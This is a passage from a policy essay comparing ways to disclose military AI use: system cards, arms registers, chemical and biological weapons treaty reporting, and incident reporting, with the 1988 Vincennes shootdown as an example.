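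A government that volunteers for a demonstration will probably show the weapon it is proudest of. Miotto sees this as an incentive to take part, and he may be right, but visitors would learn more from demonstrations of every weapon that meets an agreed description.

### System cards for models that armies use

System cards are a practical option because AI companies already publish them with many of their models. A card can describe a model's strengths and weaknesses without giving outsiders access to the model. Shoker and colleagues want cards for military models to cover the risk that people will rely too much on the models, so that outsiders can better understand an accident.

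However, judged against the arms record, cards are a poor way to disclose military AI. They describe a product, whereas the Register is useful because it identifies an owner. In the earlier example of an army that licenses a general-purpose model to compare plans of attack, the model may well have a detailed public card, but a neighbouring government could read all of it without learning that the army was a customer.

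The developer writes the card, and it may not know about a military customer either if a cloud company or defence contractor resold the model. Even if it did, it would have little reason to mention the customer because, unlike an arms exporter, it would not need to do so to get a licence.

Checking the cards is also difficult. The workshop report points out that they often describe a base model, while outsiders can use only a later version that the company has trained to behave more safely. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the tests. A military customer might receive yet another version, with some of the usual restrictions removed. Rivals may also exaggerate a model's abilities in order to deter an enemy, or understate them to avoid alarm. The workshop proposed joint red-team tests. These might work between allies, but it is hard to imagine Chinese and American testers probing each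 other's military models.

Miotto doubts that states would publish cards for their most advanced military systems. Listing a model's errors on a card would help an enemy, while omitting them would mislead everyone else.

Cards could still support a national report. If a government reported which model its headquarters used and for what purpose, a reader could look up that model's card, as readers of the Register can look up a named type of aircraft.

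### Are arms registers the wrong model?

Some difficulties in all these proposals come from treating AI like a shipment of tanks. Critics could reasonably argue that negotiators should start instead from treaties on dangerous materials, because these have dealt with civilian industry and secret programmes for decades.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best candidate for a model. Like AI, many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary civilian uses. Companies that make or use more than set amounts of certain chemicals must tell a national authority, which passes the information to an international organisation in The Hague. Its inspectors can then visit the plants. These rules fix two of the Register's main weaknesses by covering domestic production and providing an outside check. Nuclear inspections work similarly for uranium and plutonium.

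But these checks depend on physical material. Inspectors can weigh uranium or analyse a sample from a chemical plant. Targeting software has no weight to measure, and an army could delete it before the inspectors arrived. Members of the chemical treaty have also given up chemical weapons, so in return for opening its factories, each gets some assurance that its neighbours have given them up too. A duty only to report AI would offer nothing similar. Even with these advantages, Syria's first declaration under the treaty, in 2013, left out so much that inspectors spent years trying to fill the gaps.

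The route that chemical data take, from companies through a national authority to other states, would be easier to copy than the inspections.

Biological weapons are a closer but discouraging match for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, although the report by Shoker and colleagues counts it among the treaties with third-party verification. Since 1987, its members have instead exchanged yearly forms about their laboratories and related activities. The experts whose views Puscas collected describe the returns as scant and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff, but the experts see unwillingness as the larger and more persistent problem, whereas the Stimson Center's study of the ATT put more of the blame on resources. Some forms are wrong because officials ran out of time or agencies failed to coordinate, and others report no major change in countries whose biotechnology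 industry has visibly advanced. Critics also complain that the questions are becoming outdated as science advances.

These failures closely resemble those of arms reporting, so replacing one model with the other would not avoid them. They suggest that reports will be patchy, whichever form is used, in a field where civilian and military work overlap, science moves quickly and nobody inspects.

Incident reporting is a stronger alternative because it starts from what a system did. Horowitz and Scharre point out that other governments can observe an autonomous weapon's behaviour even though they can't see its code. Their records can therefore provide a kind of mirror comparison for incident reports, even when an army built the weapon for itself. If one of the army's drones crosses a border, the neighbour's radar may also record the crossing.

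In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. American officials first said the plane had been outside its air corridor and descending towards the ship. Their own inquiry soon found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, and Iran had its own evidence. The case also shows how hard it can be to assign blame between people and machines. Shoker and colleagues list a misidentification by the ship's Aegis combat system among the causes, but the American inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread it.

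The record of incident agreements is mixed. The 1972 agreement has a good reputation for preventing accidental clashes at sea. China and the United States signed similar agreements in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that their ships and aircraft have continued to have incidents. A hotline also fails if the other side won't answer, as when the Chinese military refused a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

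Incident reports can't replace advance notice, because a neighbour that first hears about a weapon after it malfunctions has lost the chance to ask about it beforehand. The reports also depend on a second government to give its side. If an army's targeting software picks out the wrong house in a civil war, the only official report will come from that army.
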